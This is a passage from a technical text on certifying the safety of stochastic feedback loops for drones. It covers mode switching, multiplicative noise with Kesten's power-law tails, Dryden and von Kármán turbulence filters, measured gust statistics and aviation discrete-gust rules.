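The 0.404 added in the gusty state accounts for the gusts still to come. In a gusty step, the noise raises x²/9 by up to 0.01 on average, but with probability 0.02 the spell ends and the 0.404 is removed, an average decrease of 0.0081 per step. In a calm step, the chance that a gusty spell starts adds 0.0008 on average. Over 100 steps, the failure probability is at most 19% from a calm start and 60% from a gusty one.

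A cruder certificate uses one barrier function for all modes and needs no switching probabilities. If the function meets its condition under every mode's law, it is valid however the modes alternate. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Jagtap and Zamani, 2021) uses either a common function or multiple barrier functions to bound the probability of reaching given regions. For the example loop, using a common function means treating every step as gusty, and even the sharper formula of Santoyo and colleagues then gives a bound of 63%.

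Estimating the switching probabilities takes a long record, because the accuracy depends on the number of switches, which measuring the wind more often does not increase. A log of 5,500 steps would contain about ten gusty spells. With ten onsets in 5,000 calm steps, the 95% confidence interval for the onset probability runs from 0.001 to 0.0037, and the probability that a spell ends is just as uncertain. The barrier condition is linear in the probabilities, so the verifier can cover the whole range by checking its extremes. In the example loop, covering this range raises the bound to 36% for a calm start and leaves no guarantee for a gusty start. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Markov Jump Linear Systems with Uncertain Dynamics* (Rickard, Badings and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to design controllers for linear systems with switching modes when the transition probabilities are known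 only as intervals, or not at all.

The model also assumes that a spell is equally likely to end at any step, however long it has lasted. If spells have a typical length, the state must also include a timer. In *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Xia and Cosner (2026) point out that earlier certificates cover jumps at random, on a timer or at the controller's choice, but not those triggered when the state reaches a boundary, as when a ball hits the ground. Their certificate must fall at a fixed rate between contacts and must not rise on average at a contact. The proof must also rule out infinitely many contacts in a finite time. In 200 simulated episodes of dribbling a ball, a safety filter built on the certificate reduced collisions from 68 to zero.

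### When the controller cannot observe the mode

As with an unmeasured gust, a controller that ignores the mode can keep its certificate if its output satisfies the condition in every mode. But the engineer doesn't know which mode the run starts in, and so can't tell whether the 19% or the 60% applies. The safe choice is 60%. If the share of gusty starts equals the long-run share of gusty steps, one in eleven, the average over starts is 23%. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* describes a method that treats the initial mode as a random variable in this way.

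A controller that adapts to the weather has to infer the mode from past disturbances. A disturbance of 0.3 multiplies the odds of gusty air by 18, and one close to zero divides them by three, so in the example loop a few steps are usually enough to identify the mode. But the control input now depends on the inferred odds, so the state must include them too. Errors in these odds matter most just after a switch to gusty air, when the controller still acts as if the air were calm.

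Sensors may also reveal the mode only roughly. In *Control of Markov Jump Linear Systems with Uncertain Lumpable Cluster Observations* (2026), a drone can develop several faults, and its controller observes only which group the current fault belongs to. The probability of staying in one of the groups is uncertain, with a nominal value of 0.95. Designing for the worst case makes the controller conservative, but this caution becomes beneficial as the faults within a group differ more.

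### Average risk and the risk on a given day

Gusty spells can last much longer than a run. Suppose that one day in twenty is gusty from morning to night and the others are calm. On a gusty day, the example loop's state has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is outside 0.75 about 13% of the time. Over 100 steps it almost always crosses that limit at least once:

| Limit 0.75, 100 steps | Failure probability |
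|---|---|
| Calm day | at most 0.068% |
| Gusty day | at least 93% |
| Average over all days | about 5% |
| Certified from a Gaussian fitted to the pooled disturbances | about 1.4% |

The 5% is correct as a long-run average, but the failure probability on any given day is not 5%. The average also does not show how failures cluster. If ten drones fly on the same day and each fails independently with probability 5%, the probability that all ten fail is about 10⁻¹³. When they share the same weather, it is over 2%.

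A log that pools runs from different conditions can be used to estimate only the average failure probability. For example, a log might record one run a day for 1,000 days, with about 50 failures and no note of the weather. The loop might fail with probability 5% every day, or it might be nearly safe on calm days and nearly certain to fail on gusty ones, which make up one day in 20. No statistical method can distinguish these cases from the outcomes alone. To estimate the risk on a gusty day, the engineer needs a weather label for each day or several runs from the same day. The 5% average also holds only while the share of gusty days stays the same. If that share doubled, the average would be about 10%.

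Pooling single disturbances instead of whole runs does not even give the correct average. The pooled standard deviation is 0.118, and a certificate that treats the disturbances as independent Gaussian draws with that deviation gives the 1.4% in the table. This is too high for a calm day and far too low for a gusty one. It is also below the average, because this method spreads the gusty steps evenly over all runs.

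Aviation engineers have long had to choose between these two kinds of probability. *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* (Pullen, Walter and Enge, 2011) distinguishes average risk, which weights every unknown condition by its probability, from specific risk, which assumes that every credible condition that could be known in advance occurs. Aircraft navigation uses specific risk. WAAS, the American system that broadcasts corrections to satellite positions, gives each aircraft a bound that the true error should exceed with probability at most 10⁻⁷, even in the worst such conditions.

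The drawback is a very wide bound. In quarterly records from 2004 to 2010, the bound was on average more than five times the quarter's largest error. Pullen and colleagues estimate that the records contain 28 million to 140 million independent samples, and that a bound that was exact on average would have failed about 3 to 14 times in that many samples. They suggest that cars and ships could divide the horizontal bound by 2.5, from 15–20 m to 6–8 m, though they call this figure preliminary.

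They also argue that average risk can be used to value information. In the example loop, a wind gauge that grounds the drone on gusty days would cut the average failure probability from about 5% to below 0.07%, but the drone would lose one flying day in twenty. This is a good reason to calculate the average, but it doesn't make the average a suitable safety requirement. An insurer of thousands of flights can work with the 5% average, but a person standing under the drone on a gusty day faces a 93% probability of failure.

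### Changes that nobody modelled

No certificate survives an arbitrary change in the noise everywhere. Something has to limit either where the change happens or how large it is.

VeRecycle restricts where the noise law can change and treats the changed region as unsafe. Its certified probability is the smaller of p and 1 − 1/m, where m is the lowest value of the certificate V in that region. Lutz and colleagues prove that the same certificate can't support a higher probability without further knowledge of the change, because the new dynamics might trap the loop at the state in the region where V is lowest, and V would then never decrease.

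For a neural V, the exact minimum m is hard to find. VeRecycle divides the region into cells and passes intervals through the network to get a guaranteed lower bound on V in each cell. Underestimating m lowers the certified probability, but the guarantee still holds.

The VeRecycle experiments used a simulated robot in a three-by-three grid of rooms, with nine navigation tasks and an unknown change in one of seven rooms. Training a new certificate from scratch, with the changed room treated as unsafe, took about 15 minutes per task. For the two tasks whose original certificates were high everywhere outside the start and target rooms, VeRecycle retained an average probability of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for training from scratch and 0.64 for refining the old certificate. Refining did better than VeRecycle when the original certificate had needlessly low values in the changed room, but it took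 much more computation.

VeRecycle is most useful when the robot has several routes. In one test, a change in a room on the planned route reduced that route's certified probability to zero, and VeRecycle found a detour using four other certified controllers with a combined probability of at least 0.33. Averaged over all seven rooms, the best route had a certified probability of 0.38 with VeRecycle, compared with 0.42 after refinement and 0.20 after training from scratch. When the changed room was next to the target, the probability was only 0.24 with VeRecycle, compared with 0.40 after refinement.

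The same reasoning applies to the example loop with its limit at 3. Suppose an open door lets in an unknown draught wherever |x| is at least 1.5, where the barrier x²/9 is at least 0.25. The loop enters that region within 100 steps with probability at most 0.111/0.25 = 44%, so it stays safe over those steps with probability at least 56%, whatever the draught does. But a change in the weather affects every state, including the initial ones, where V is at most 1, so VeRecycle can't recover any guarantee.

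If a change in the noise affects every state, the engineer has to limit its size. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) points to barrier certificates for noise laws known only to lie within a given set. If the barrier condition holds for every law in the set, the law can also change within the set from step to step, on any schedule. In the example loop, the bound of 16% for a standard deviation of 0.12 covers any drift that stays below 0.12. If wear raises the standard deviation from 0.1 by half a percent a week, this bound holds for 36 weeks. The certificate can't show that the standard deviation has passed 0.12 in week 37, so detecting this requires change-point tests on logged data or alarms in operation.

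## Noise that depends on the state or the control

The same gust shakes a fast drone harder than a hovering one, so the noise distribution depends on the drone's speed, even when the weather is steady and the gusts are independent from step to step. A safety certificate that assumes one fixed noise distribution can be false for such a loop, and the error can be large because the dependence changes the tails of the state distribution as well as its variance.

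### Why many tools assume added noise

Many verification tools assume dynamics of the form x' = f(x, u) + w, where the law of w ignores both the state x and the control u. The distribution of the next state is then a fixed density that f shifts from place to place. If w is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and m = f(x, u), the next state lands between a and b with probability

Φ((b − m)/σ) − Φ((a − m)/σ),

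where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Only m changes with the state, so a verifier that knows the range of m over a cell of states can bound this probability for the whole cell.

*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* builds on this formula. Its certificate is constant on each cell, so the expected next value is a sum of these constants, weighted by the transition probabilities. A linear change of coordinates makes the noise components independent, and each transition probability becomes a product of differences like the one above, one per dimension. Linear bounds on these products reduce the joint search for a certificate and a controller to a linear program. If the noise covariance varied with the state, no single change of coordinates would work for every cell, and the method would need new bounds on the transition probabilities.

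The supermartingale proof does not require the noise to be additive. Line (1) holds the state fixed and averages V(f(x, π(x), w)) over a fresh w, so f may amplify, distort or suppress the disturbance in any known way. For example, Gaussian noise with a state-dependent standard deviation s(x) can be written as s(x)w, where w is standard Gaussian. The distribution of w stays the same at every step, and the dependence on the state becomes part of f. The theorems of both Žikelić and colleagues and Badings and colleagues cover this general form. In the experiments of Žikelić and colleagues, however, the two-dimensional system and the pendulum both have additive noise.

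### Physical sources

Aerodynamic drag grows with the square of the airspeed. A head-on gust that raises the airspeed from v to v + g adds drag proportional to (v + g)² − v² = 2vg + g². A gust of 1 m/s therefore adds 41 units of force at 20 m/s, 21 at 10 m/s and 1 in hover.

Actuators often have errors proportional to the command. Suppose a controller asks for u = −bx and the machine delivers u(1 + ηz), where z is standard Gaussian. With x' = x + u + w as the underlying dynamics, the loop becomes

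x' = (1 − b − bηz)x + w.

A sensor whose error grows in proportion to distance gives the same equation, because the controller multiplies the measurement error by b.

Strong corrections can then destabilize the loop. Ignoring w, each step multiplies the average of x² by (1 − b)² + b²η². A controller with b = 1.6 overcorrects, but with only additive noise (η = 0) this factor is 0.36 and the loop is stable. If the actuator's errors are half the size of the command (η = 0.5), the factor is 1, and the variance grows without limit because w adds to it at every step.

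Noise that scales with the control can make a system impossible to stabilize. The system x' = 2x + u(1 + ηz) + w doubles any deviation at each step if left uncontrolled. Even the best command at each state multiplies the expected squared deviation by 4η²/(1 + η²), before w adds to it. This factor is at least 1 when η is 0.58 or more, so the expected squared deviation then grows without limit under any controller, neural or not.

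Digailova and Kurzhanski (2005), in *Reachability Analysis Under Control-Dependent Stochastic Noise*, describe noise that depends on the control as typical of feedback loops that run over communication channels. They study linear systems in continuous time whose Brownian noise is proportional to the control. Their reachable set contains the points that some control can bring the state close to, in mean-square distance, at the final time. This set is a bounded ellipsoid even with no limit on the control, because a larger control moves the average state further but also scatters the state more.

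### Controllers that steer into noise

Training a controller under a fixed noise law does not penalize it for the extra noise caused by some states or by large commands. Suppose a drone has to cover a fixed distance, and its position picks up noise at each step with a standard deviation proportional to its speed v. The variance per step is proportional to v² and the number of steps to 1/v, so the total variance is proportional to v. Under a model with the same noise at every speed, the total variance would be proportional to 1/v. Doubling the speed would therefore halve the predicted variance but double the real one, and training that used this model to reduce risk would make the drone fly faster.

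Training the controller and the certificate together does not correct a noise model that omits dependence on the state or the control, because both use the same model. If the model includes the dependence, joint training can steer the loop away from noisy states. Kong and colleagues train jointly with noise that depends on the state but not on the control. Their controllers can learn to avoid a noisy region, but training does not reward gentler commands for producing less actuator noise.

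### Multiplicative noise in the example loop

To make the noise in the example loop depend on the state, replace the factor 0.8 with a random one:

x' = (0.8 + kz)x + w,

where z is standard Gaussian and independent of w and of the past. The term kzx is called multiplicative noise. With the example loop's weak control, b = 0.2, actuator noise alone would need η = 2.75 to produce k = 0.55, so large values of k represent noise in the machine's physics.

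Squaring and averaging gives

E[x'²] = (0.64 + k²)E[x²] + 0.01.

The state's variance converges only if 0.64 + k² is below 1, which requires k below 0.6. Its limit is then 0.01/(0.36 − k²). At k = 0.55 the state's long-run standard deviation is 0.417, compared with 0.167 in the additive model. At k = 0.6 the variance grows without bound.

The risk grows most at large deviations. From x = 0.5, the next state is 0.75 or more with probability 0.023% in the additive model and 11.6% at k = 0.55. For a limit of 0.75, the certified failure probability over 100 steps is 0.068%. Rounding |x| down to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 or 0.5 after each step can only reduce the risk, so it gives a lower bound on the true failure probability. The resulting five-state Markov chain fails with probability above 6% at k = 0.55, almost ninety times the certified value.

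The difference between x' and 0.8x has a standard deviation of √(0.01 + k²x²). At k = 0.55, this is at most 0.104 while |x| stays below 0.05, but 0.42 at x = 0.75. An engineer who logs the loop only near x = 0 would measure a standard deviation close to 0.1 and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the additive model fits.

### Kesten's theorem

Both z and w are Gaussian, but for any k above 0 and below about 1.7 the state eventually has a power-law tail. This follows from a theorem that Harry Kesten proved in 1973 about recursions of the form x' = Ax + B, where the pairs (A, B) are independent and identically distributed. In the example loop, A = 0.8 + kz and B = w. Leaving out some technical conditions, the theorem has two parts:

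1. If the average of log|A| is negative, the state settles into a stationary distribution.
2. If some α > 0 satisfies E|A|^α = 1, and B has lighter tails than a power law of exponent α, then the probability that |x| exceeds a large level t falls like t^(−α).

The power law comes from long runs of steps that amplify the state. At k = 0.55, about 36% of steps have a multiplier with absolute value above 1. The probability of n such steps in a row shrinks exponentially with n, but the state grows exponentially over them, so the probability that the state exceeds a given level falls as a power of that level.

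*Speculation and Power Law* (2016) points out that the exponent α depends only on the multiplier, which must exceed 1 with positive probability. Halving w in the example loop would halve the state but leave α unchanged. Bounding z would not necessarily remove the power-law tail. If z were uniformly distributed with the same variance, the tail at k = 0.55 would still be a power law, because the multiplier would range from −0.15 to 1.75.

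| k | Long-run standard deviation of x | Tail exponent α | Increase in mean time to failure when a distant limit doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | None (Gaussian tail) | Faster than any fixed factor |
| 0.3 | 0.192 | 5.7 | About 52 times |
| 0.5 | 0.302 | 2.6 | About 6 times |
| 0.55 | 0.417 | 2.3 | About 5 times |
| 0.6 | Infinite | 2 | About 4 times |

The last column uses a result on exit times. *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations* (Rhee, Ryu and Seo, 2025) proves that the average time until |x| first exceeds R grows like R^α if the average of log|A| is negative, but only like log R if it is positive. In the second case, raising R adds very little time. In the example loop, the average of log|A| becomes positive at about k = 1.7. For k between 0.6 and 1.7, the loop still has a stationary distribution, but its variance is infinite.

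The theorem extends to higher dimensions and to some nonlinear loops. *Heavy tail properties of stationary solutions of multidimensional stochastic recursions* (Guivarc'h, 2006) shows that random matrices generally have the same effect on a state with several components. Charles Goldie extended the result to some nonlinear recursions that satisfy a contraction condition, as *Large deviations for solutions to stochastic recurrence equations under Kesten's condition* (2013) notes. A neural feedback loop may meet that condition, but an engineer would have to check it for each controller.

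Light-tailed disturbances therefore do not guarantee a light-tailed state. Methods that need moments of the state, or exponential bounds on its tail, can fail even when both z and w meet every condition in "Light and heavy tails".

### Why the loose certificate survives

For the limit of 3, the barrier B(x) = x²/9 satisfies

E[B(x')] = (0.64 + k²)B(x) + 0.00111.

The right-hand side is at most B(x) + 0.00111 for every k up to 0.6, so the certified bound of 11.1% over 100 steps is unchanged. In the additive loop, the controller removes 36% of B at each step, but the simple barrier proof does not use this decrease. Multiplicative noise can therefore cancel the whole decrease before the condition fails.

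The infinite variance at k = 0.6 does not contradict the bound, because the variance becomes infinite only as the number of steps goes to infinity. Starting from 0, it grows by 0.01 per step and reaches 1 after 100 steps, when the average of x²/9 is 0.111. The bound is much less pessimistic here than in the additive model. Once the loop has settled, its state is beyond the limit of 3 at roughly one step in 500, whereas in the additive model that limit is 18 standard deviations away.

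Slightly above k = 0.6, a constant allowance for the rise in B no longer gives a useful bound. At k = 0.61, B can rise by 0.0132 in a single step near the limit, so the allowances for 100 steps add up to more than 1. A certificate that changes with time still gives a bound of 21%, because its allowance is proportional to B rather than set by the worst state at every step.

### Barriers in continuous time

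In continuous time, a diffusion term s(x) dW, where W is Brownian motion, represents state-dependent noise. For a state with one component, a certificate V then changes at the average rate

V'(x)f(x, u) + ½s(x)²V''(x),

where f is now the drift, the rate of change without noise. State dependence adds no new term to this formula, but the verifier has to bound the product of two functions that both vary across a cell. V must also have a second derivative, so Kong and colleagues use smooth sigmoid networks instead of the more common ReLU networks.

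Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, also allow state-dependent diffusion, with the control acting only on the drift. One barrier they discuss grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set and guarantees safety with probability 1. For the system dx = (x + u)dt + σ dW, where x must stay below 1, they show that this barrier requires a command that grows without limit as x approaches 1, in proportion to σ²/(1 − x). They propose a barrier that only has to avoid decreasing on average. It needs milder commands but certifies a safety probability below 1.

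When the noise depends on the control, this approach can no longer guarantee safety with probability 1. Replacing σ with ηu in the same example makes the noise grow with the command and turns the barrier condition into a quadratic inequality in u. No command satisfies this inequality when x is within about 4η² of the limit (about 0.04 for η = 0.1), because any command strong enough to overcome the outward drift adds too much noise.

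### What the wider class costs

In discrete time, noise that depends on the state or the control adds computation partly because the verifier needs a finer grid. The method of Badings and colleagues needs a grid spacing inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant of f, and that constant has to hold for every disturbance. The example loop has no such constant when z is Gaussian, because 0.8 + kz is unbounded. Cutting z off at four standard deviations affects a run of 100 steps with probability at most 0.6%. At k = 0.55, the constant is then 3.0 instead of 0.8, so the grid has to be 3.75 times finer in each dimension. If the increase is the same in every dimension, a two-dimensional problem needs 14 times as many cells and a three-dimensional one needs 53 times as many.

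For an ordinary certificate V, we can partly avoid this problem by using the average size of the multiplier, 0.84 here, instead of the worst case, because the proof compares expected values at neighbouring states. A second source of noise also adds a dimension to the disturbance space, which increases the number of cells from 100 to 10,000 at the same resolution. In the example loop, though, z and w can share one dimension, because kzx + w is a single Gaussian disturbance with a state-dependent standard deviation.

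Kong and colleagues measured the cost in continuous time on systems whose noise in each component is 0.2 times that component. They certified a reach-avoid probability of 95% in each case:

| State variables | Average run time | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 seconds | 607 |
| 3 | 11 minutes | 7,319 |
| 4 | 71 minutes | 61,228 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 342,208 |

The number of state variables seems to matter more than whether the noise depends on the state. An inverted pendulum with constant noise and two state variables took seven minutes, longer than the two-variable system in the table, though its controller was also more complicated. The noise in the table's systems is also weak, offsetting only about 1% of the rate at which the controlled drift reduces the squared distance from the origin. In the example loop at k = 0.55, the noise offsets 84%.

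A sampling-based version of the method handled ten state variables in about 10 to 90 seconds, depending on the number of samples. It checks the conditions only at randomly chosen states, so they may fail in a small part of the state space. The certified probability holds only if the conditions are met throughout the state space.

Researchers do not always use state-dependent noise, even when their tools allow it. Kong and colleagues also trained a controller for the XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft. They kept the noise constant, although lift and drag depend on airspeed in their model. Airspeed is already one of the three state variables, so gust noise that grows with airspeed would not add a dimension to the state. Training took 23 hours with constant noise.

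| Work | State-dependent noise | Control-dependent noise | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* | Needs new bounds on transition probabilities | Needs new bounds on transition probabilities | Published formulas assume added Gaussian noise |
| Žikelić and colleagues, Badings and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Bounded state space and a Lipschitz constant for f |
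| Kong and colleagues | Yes | Only with a fixed controller | Brownian noise |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Brownian noise |
| Digailova and Kurzhanski | No | Yes | Linear systems and mean-square distance |

Once the controller is fixed, u = π(x), so control-dependent noise depends only on the state. An engineer can then verify the controller with a tool that allows only state-dependent noise, provided that substituting π(x) for u leaves the noise a smooth enough function of the state. All these methods still require a formula for how the noise varies. Estimating it takes data from fast flight, large commands and long sensor ranges, where the noise is strongest.

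## Wind turbulence models as disturbance laws

Wind is the main disturbance for most drones, and aircraft engineers have standard statistical models of it, most commonly the Dryden and von Kármán turbulence models, which both appear in US military specifications. Drone research often uses simpler models. Cole and Wickenheiser (2019), in *Spatio-Temporal Wind Modeling for UAV Simulations*, list studies that represent wind as a constant push, a sine wave or white noise. They point out that white noise has the same power at every frequency, unlike measured wind. The Dryden and von Kármán models have realistic spectra, but they make a certificate much harder to compute and add their own assumptions.

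### The Dryden filter

The Dryden model produces gusts by passing white noise through a filter. It has three parameters: the standard deviation σ of the gust speed, a length scale L over which the wind stays similar, and the airspeed V, which is the aircraft's speed relative to the air. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, gives the transfer function for gusts along the direction of flight as

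H(s) = σ √(2L/(πV)) · 1 / (1 + (L/V)s),

and for sideways and vertical gusts as

H(s) = σ √(L/(πV)) · (1 + √3(L/V)s) / (1 + (L/V)s)².

Multiplying by s means taking the rate of change, so the first formula describes a gust speed g that satisfies

(L/V) · dg/dt + g = σ √(2L/(πV)) · white noise.

Without fresh noise, g would shrink by a factor of exp(−Vt/L) in t seconds. Fresh noise is independent of the past, so it adds nothing to the correlation between the gust now and the gust t seconds later, which is also exp(−Vt/L). For samples Δ seconds apart, the result is the autoregressive noise of "Independence between time steps", with

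r = exp(−VΔ/L).

With a length scale of 10 m, an airspeed of 8 m/s and 50 samples a second, r = exp(−0.016) = 0.984. The drone crosses only 16 cm of air between samples, so the gust hardly changes. For sideways and vertical gusts, the correlation is exp(−Vt/L) · (1 − Vt/(2L)), which is 0.976 between consecutive samples. This correlation turns negative once the drone has flown more than two length scales.

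If the example loop's disturbance is such a gust along the direction of flight, still with standard deviation 0.1, the state's standard deviation is 0.483. The state then has a 12% probability of being beyond 0.75 at the last step, compared with 0.0007% for independent disturbances.

To restore the Markov property, the certificate's augmented state has to include the filter's internal state. The gust along the direction of flight needs one variable, and the sideways and vertical gusts need two each, for a total of five. The present speed of a vertical gust is not enough, because two gusts with the same speed can have different expected futures. The standard models also include gusts that rotate the aircraft. In the version that Cole and Wickenheiser tabulate, roll, pitch and yaw each need one more first-order filter, which brings the total to eight.

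A rigid drone already has twelve state variables for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. With ten cells per variable, adding five filter variables multiplies the number of grid cells by 100,000. Kong and colleagues needed 32 hours for five state variables in total.

The parameters also vary during a flight. In Cole and Wickenheiser's low-altitude formulas, the vertical length scale equals the height above ground, and the horizontal length scale is about 67 m at a height of 10 m. Using 67 m instead of 10 m raises r to 0.998. The filter therefore depends on the drone's height and airspeed, so the noise is state-dependent here too.

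Published versions of the filter differ too. Becker and Atkins (2026), in *Geometric Control Analysis of an Internally Actuated Flying Wing*, write the sideways and vertical spectra so that a length scale of 50 m describes the same gusts as 100 m in Huang's formula. An engineer who takes the filter from one document and the length scale from another can therefore get the length scale wrong by a factor of two.

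### The von Kármán spectrum

A spectrum shows how the variance of the wind is spread over frequencies. If Ω is the spatial frequency in radians per metre, the von Kármán spectrum for gusts along the direction of flight is

Φ(Ω) = σ² · (2L/π) / (1 + (1.339LΩ)²)^(5/6).

The Dryden spectrum has (LΩ)² where the von Kármán spectrum has (1.339LΩ)², and an exponent of 1 instead of 5/6. At high frequencies, the von Kármán spectrum falls like Ω^(−5/3), as turbulence theory predicts, while the Dryden spectrum falls like Ω^(−2). *Physics Informed Reconstruction of Four-Dimensional Atmospheric Wind Fields Using Multi-UAS Swarm Observations* (2026) notes that the von Kármán form matches measured wind better.

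The difference matters most for fast control loops. With L = 10 m and V = 8 m/s, the von Kármán model has a third more power than the Dryden model at 1.3 Hz and 2.4 times as much at 8 Hz. Cole and Wickenheiser treat both models as valid only up to 8 Hz, but a controller that samples 50 times a second can respond to motion at up to 25 Hz.

No filter with finitely many states reproduces the von Kármán spectrum exactly. The transfer function of such a filter is a ratio of polynomials in s, so its spectrum is a ratio of polynomials in Ω². At high frequencies, this ratio can fall like Ω^(−2) or Ω^(−4), but not like Ω^(−5/3), as the von Kármán spectrum does. Every certificate with a finite augmented state therefore relies on an approximation, and a better approximation over a wider band of frequencies takes more states.

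For a linear loop, the engineer can make this approximation safe by choosing a filter whose spectrum is nowhere below the von Kármán spectrum. The filter's gusts then have the same law as von Kármán gusts plus independent Gaussian noise. If the loop starts at the centre of a convex, symmetric safe set, Anderson's inequality shows that the extra noise cannot raise the probability of staying inside. The certified bound therefore also holds for von Kármán gusts.

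A neural feedback loop is generally nonlinear, so the inequality does not apply. The engineer can instead drive the exact and approximate gust models with the same white noise and treat the difference between their outputs as an additional bounded disturbance. The failure bound must then include the small probability that this difference exceeds its limit.

### Hovering and turning

Both models assume that the wind is Gaussian, stationary and frozen. Frozen turbulence is a fixed pattern of gusts that the aircraft crosses at constant airspeed V, so dividing a distance in the pattern by V gives the time taken to cross it. This is a good approximation for an airliner, which crosses a 10 m gust in about a twentieth of a second. It is less accurate for a slow drone, because the gusts can change while the drone is crossing them.

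The table shows what the Dryden filter gives for a drone in a steady 8 m/s wind with a length scale of 10 m.

| Flight | Airspeed | Gust correlation time | Correlation at 50 samples a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwind, 8 m/s over the ground | 16 m/s | 0.6 s | 0.969 |
| Hovering over a fixed point | 8 m/s | 1.25 s | 0.984 |
| Downwind, 7 m/s over the ground | 1 m/s | 10 s | 0.998 |
| Drifting with the wind | 0 | Infinite | 1 |

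In the last row, the modeled gust never changes. The same is true for a drone hovering in air with no mean wind, for example among rising thermals. In reality, the drone would still feel changing gusts because eddies form and decay. This error can make a proof too optimistic, because a controller with integral action, which adds up past errors, can cancel a constant push completely but not a changing one.

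Cole and Wickenheiser's formulas use the mean wind speed in place of the airspeed. This is correct for hovering in a steady wind, where the two are equal, but not for fast flight in light wind. At an airspeed of 15 m/s in a 2 m/s wind, the formulas give gusts that last 5 s instead of 0.7 s.

Turning the aircraft causes another problem because the filters describe gusts along its own axes. If a hovering drone yaws by 90 degrees, a simulation that keeps running the filters unchanged turns the gust with the drone, so a gust from the north becomes one from the east.

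The filters also do not store the drone's past positions. A drone flying a circle of radius 5 m at 8 m/s in air with no mean wind returns to its starting point after 3.9 s. In a frozen turbulence pattern it would meet the same gust there as before, but the filter's gusts at those two times have a correlation of only 0.04.

A model of the wind as a function of position avoids both problems. Huang's statistical turbulence, for example, is a sum of waves with random amplitudes drawn from the von Kármán spectrum. Such a field can also model correlated winds at several aircraft, as in Hu and Prandini's study of two aircraft. However, it is much harder to verify than to simulate, because the certificate would have to include each wave's random constants as state variables, and a realistic field has many waves.

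### Measured gusts

The standard spectra fit real wind fairly well. Cole and Wickenheiser cite measurements from a small drone and a vehicle-mounted anemometer that matched the models except for slightly more power at low frequencies. But a spectrum determines only variances and correlations, and many non-Gaussian processes have the same spectrum as a Gaussian one.

Wächter, Heißelmann and colleagues (2012), in *The Turbulent Nature of the Atmospheric Boundary Layer*, compared measured changes in wind speed over 3 seconds with a Gaussian law with the same standard deviation. Changes of seven standard deviations were about ten million times as likely as the Gaussian law predicts, so they should happen about once an hour instead of once in 1,250 years.

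*Small and Large Scale Fluctuations in Atmospheric Wind Speeds* describes the distribution of changes in wind speed as having roughly exponential tails. Under a two-sided exponential law with the same standard deviation, a change of at least seven standard deviations has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 20 million times the Gaussian value and close to the measured factor. The tails get heavier as the time interval shrinks. In the autoregressive model, the noise added at each step nearly equals the change in wind speed, so these data contradict the assumption of Gaussian noise.

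When the noise has exponential tails, polynomial barriers of every degree still have a finite expectation, but the engineer has to compute it from the measured moments. This noise is not sub-Gaussian, so the guarantee for Liu and colleagues' reachable sets no longer holds.

Over short periods, wind speed is closer to Gaussian than its changes are. Wächter and colleagues analysed a month of data, recorded ten times a second at a height of 100 m on a North Sea platform. Within a single ten-minute period, deviations from the mean looked Gaussian. Over the whole month they did not, because the standard deviation changed from one period to the next, roughly following a log-normal distribution. Selecting only periods with a mean wind of 9 to 11 m/s did not remove the effect.

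Even moderate variation of this kind makes extreme deviations much more likely. If about two thirds of the periods have a standard deviation within a factor of 1.5 of the median, a deviation of five times the overall standard deviation is about 1,500 times as likely as under a single Gaussian law. For a flight of a few minutes, a Gaussian law for the wind speed may be adequate if its σ is right for that flight.

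*Statistical analysis of wind speed fluctuation and increments* (2008) found that σ, the standard deviation of the fluctuations, grows in proportion to the mean wind speed. The timing of gusts is harder to model. *On the statistics of wind gusts* reports that the waiting times between strong gusts follow a power law. Neither a Dryden filter nor random switching between a calm and a gusty mode produces such waiting times, because the probability of a long wait falls exponentially in both.

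### Discrete gusts in aviation rules

Aviation rules do not rely on continuous turbulence alone. They also prescribe discrete gusts with a fixed shape, usually the 1-cosine gust

w(s) = (w_m/2) · (1 − cos(2πs/d)), for 0 ≤ s ≤ d,

where s is the distance flown into the gust, w_m its peak speed and d its length. The eCFR's *Gust and turbulence loads*, the US rule for large transport aircraft as it stood in August 2026, requires both. For discrete gusts, the distance to the peak ranges from 30 to 350 feet, and the reference gust speed is 56 feet per second (17 m/s) at sea level. The manufacturer has to try enough distances to find the worst one for each load on the structure. For continuous turbulence, the length scale is 2,500 feet and the limit intensity at sea level is 90 feet per second, before a correction for the type of aircraft. The FAA's *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014), guidance from the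 US aviation regulator, describes acceptable ways to show compliance with both requirements.

Tests with continuous turbulence and tests with isolated gusts reveal different weaknesses, so a controller that passes one may fail the other. Continuous turbulence excites an aircraft at many frequencies for a long time, which can build up vibrations in the structure. A stationary Gaussian model rarely produces the large isolated gusts that are common in measured wind. Cole and Wickenheiser make the same distinction for drones. A controller must counteract turbulence constantly and gusts only occasionally, but a gust may exceed the drone's available thrust or tilt.

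In the example loop, a moderate 1-cosine gust can cause a failure. One that lasts 50 steps and peaks at 0.2, only two standard deviations of the assumed noise, carries the state from 0 to about 0.93, past the limit of 0.75.

Wind turbine standards use discrete gusts too. *Design, Testing and Numerical Modelling of a Low-Speed Wind Tunnel Gust Generator* (2025) cites a 15 m/s gust from one standard, which takes 10 s to rise. Wächter and colleagues point out that the same standard assumes Gaussian statistics for ordinary turbulence.

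A discrete gust has no assigned probability, so passing the test does not give a failure probability. To include such gusts in a certificate, an engineer can again prove safety up to a given gust size and add the probability of meeting a larger gust. The proof treats the wind as an adversary, as covered in "Other agents that react to the controlled system". Estimating the probability of a larger gust requires data on rare gusts.

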